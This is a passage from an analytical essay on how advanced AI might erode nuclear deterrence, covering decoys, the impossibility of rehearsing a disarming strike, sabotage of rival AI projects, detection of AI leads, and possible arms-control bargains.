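An essay from the Modern War Institute suggests that software could insert fake images into a satellite feed, or that underwater drones could imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine. If ten submarines each travelled with nine such drones, the attacker would have 100 contacts to sort. A program that recognised a real submarine 95 percent of the time would recognise all ten only 60 percent of the time.

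A country with better AI might see through its rival's fakes, so Geist's argument is weaker when the gap is very large. But the attacker has to find nearly every weapon, because the defender can retaliate with the few that survive, and mesh over a road works regardless of which side has better software. Ukraine and Russia already use large numbers of decoys, which is evidence that sensors can be fooled, though not that a nuclear force could stay hidden this way for years.

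Uncertainty could also make a crisis worse. The Modern War Institute essay notes that states unsure of the nuclear balance may build more weapons and spy more aggressively, even if the same doubt discourages them from striking first.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

An attacker could practise parts of a disarming strike by trailing submarines, testing its missiles and firing interceptors at its own dummy warheads. But it could not rehearse the whole strike against the real arsenal, and it would not know if it had failed to detect a submarine. Even if full rehearsals were possible, the attacker would need more than 30 flawless ones in a row to be 95 percent confident that the chance of failure was below 9 percent.

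Pimpale calls coordination by far the biggest uncertainty in striking before the target can respond. Preparation would take months and involve submarines, bombers, hackers and missile crews, and a single leak could lead the target to disperse its forces. AI might help with the planning, but Weisiger expects a new military AI to have blind spots, as the best Go programs did. A weakness in the tracking software might not be discovered until radar detected missiles from a submarine it had missed.

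The attacker also has to choose between secrecy and leverage. If it reveals its capabilities, the other side might give in without a war, but could also start building tunnels and decoys. Missile defence makes secrecy harder, because 100,000 interceptors in orbit can't be hidden. Pimpale's most feasible attack is a surprise attack, but it would be tolerably safe only with a missile defence that the other side would see being built.

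### What a nuclear monopoly would be worth

Weisiger can hardly imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and even one successful retaliatory strike would be intolerable. This is persuasive about the present, but it assumes that hiding will stay easier, which Pimpale disputes.

His argument about politics does not depend on that assumption. Nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with countries that had no nuclear weapons, and more military power would not have given the United States the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq. So even a reliable nuclear monopoly might be of little use in everyday disputes. The early Cold War gives some support for this view. According to Pimpale, the United States was briefly able to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but its leaders recoiled from the expected deaths.

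Small, accurate warheads might weaken that restraint. Pimpale thinks a country that could disarm its rivals would have enormous leverage because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. But it would still have to convince them that it wouldn't attack if they complied, and Lonergan warns that weapons too fast or too autonomous to call back make this harder. A government that expects to be disarmed whatever it does has more reason to launch early.

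### What a lagging state could do first

The lagging state's simplest response is to build more missiles and keep more of them ready. This works in the short term because the leader has to find and destroy every addition. Later, if the leader's costs fall far enough, each new silo may cost more than the weapons that defeat it. Pimpale thinks a new submarine would take five to seven years even with excellent AI, while a country with a sufficient lead might be ready to strike in two to five. Tunnels and decoys take months, so they are more useful against a sudden threat.

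A higher state of alert costs little money but makes a false alarm more dangerous. Some governments might even automate their launch decisions.

Another response is to sabotage the AI project that would create the lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this threat, called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Under this theory, every state should be deterred from seeking dominance through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The means of sabotage range from cyberattacks on model training to missile strikes on data centres.

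Sabotage is feasible on a small scale. In 2024 an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance apparently disrupted his colleagues' training runs for months. Pimpale guesses that a state using several methods together could delay a rival by several months. A delay is worth much less than the permanent stop in the model of preventive attack, and it does nothing about AI models that already exist. Bombing a data centre could start a war, and many American ones are so close to Washington that missiles aimed at them might look like an attack on the government.

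Lonergan doubts that a state can deter its rival from developing AI. A clear threat would have to specify what the rival must not build, and nobody can describe a future superintelligence precisely or name a reliable sign that one is near. Governments may also accept the risk of sabotage if they believe the benefits would be enormous. The proposal also equates having the AI with having a military that can use it. She thinks threats against power supplies, chips and data centres might have some influence, but that deterring particular uses of AI would be easier.

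A state that stops its project also faces an assurance problem. It cannot easily prove that it has stopped, so its rivals may keep up the sabotage.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligence makes sense if it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments act rationally and understand this. But under the same conditions, a rival that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. They conclude that states would do better to cooperate, provided each can trust the other to hold back. The case for racing and the case for attacking would both weaken if nuclear-armed submarines would still survive, because losing the race would then be less frightening.

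### Gradual and abrupt gains

How much a lagging state has to fear depends on how quickly AI improves. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases in which one country leads in AI and the other is permanently behind. If AI improves gradually as countries spend more on it, the lagging country has time to adapt and would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If a small increase in resources can suddenly bring a decisive advantage, the lagging country has more reason to attack early. They also describe a middle case, "spiky AI", which is exceptional in a few fields, such as cybersecurity, but ordinary in others.

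Suppose attacking the leader's data centres would do the lagging state 30 units of harm, mostly through the war that follows, and being disarmed would do it 100. If the lagging state expects the leader to make only gradual gains, which would do it 10 units of harm, it should wait. If it sees an even chance of a sudden, decisive lead that would leave it disarmed, the expected harm from waiting is 50, so it should attack if the attack is certain to prevent that lead. But if the attack would work only half the time, it would reduce the expected harm from the lead by 25 while causing 30 itself, so waiting is again better. The prospect of a sudden gain therefore justifies an attack only if the attack is also likely to succeed.

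Abrupt progress in software might still produce gradual progress in weapons. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If AI made research ten times faster, that lead would be worth nearly six years of ordinary research. But satellites would still need factories and rockets, and experiments would take time. The lagging state could use that time to hide its forces better, if it knew what was coming.

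### Whether anyone would notice

In 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test because aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive dust. Even then, some officials refused to believe it. The Modern War Institute essay points out that superintelligence would leave no comparable physical trace, and that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised people who thought they knew how far China had got in AI. Pruet and colleagues add that important advances could happen inside a small data centre, where outsiders would have almost no chance of detecting them.

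A military build-up is easier to see. Rivals would notice thousands of launches or a large new field of interceptors, although Pimpale thinks a country might secretly turn communications satellites into radar detectors. By the time the hardware appeared, it would probably be too late to sabotage the AI that designed it, but rivals might still have time to deploy mesh and decoys and raise their alert level.

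Governments may also mistakenly believe that a lead exists. If they merely expect their weapons to become vulnerable, they have reason to build more of them and to shorten the time they allow for a decision. That could happen well before the 2030s and would be dangerous even if Pimpale's forecast is wrong.

### Whether the leader would accept limits

A treaty could limit interceptors, satellites or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign one, since only its rival would gain. In his longer analysis he is more hopeful, because the lagging country could offer minerals, access to its markets or claims in space in return. The leader would demand a lot, since it would bargain on the basis of the strength it expected to have in a few years. He thinks the lagging country should usually accept anyway, because later offers would be worse. This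 argument holds only if the gap keeps growing. A country that expects its submarines to stay hidden has little reason to make such large concessions.

The leader would also have to make its promise believable. Pimpale suggests that the leader deposit something the rival would receive if the leader cheated, such as missile designs or a copy of an AI model. The deposit has to be valuable enough that losing it would hurt the leader, but not so valuable that the rival hopes to collect it. He also imagines AI inspectors that examine secret sites and then have their memories erased. The rival would have to trust machines that the leader probably understood better, and nobody has tried such an inspection.

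The leader has one reason of its own to accept limits. If its build-up pushes a rival to adopt a policy of launching on warning, a false alarm from a faulty sensor could trigger a strike that destroys the leader's cities too. If this added just a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, the added risk over ten years would be nearly 10 percent, slightly more than the risk that made war over the province not worth fighting.
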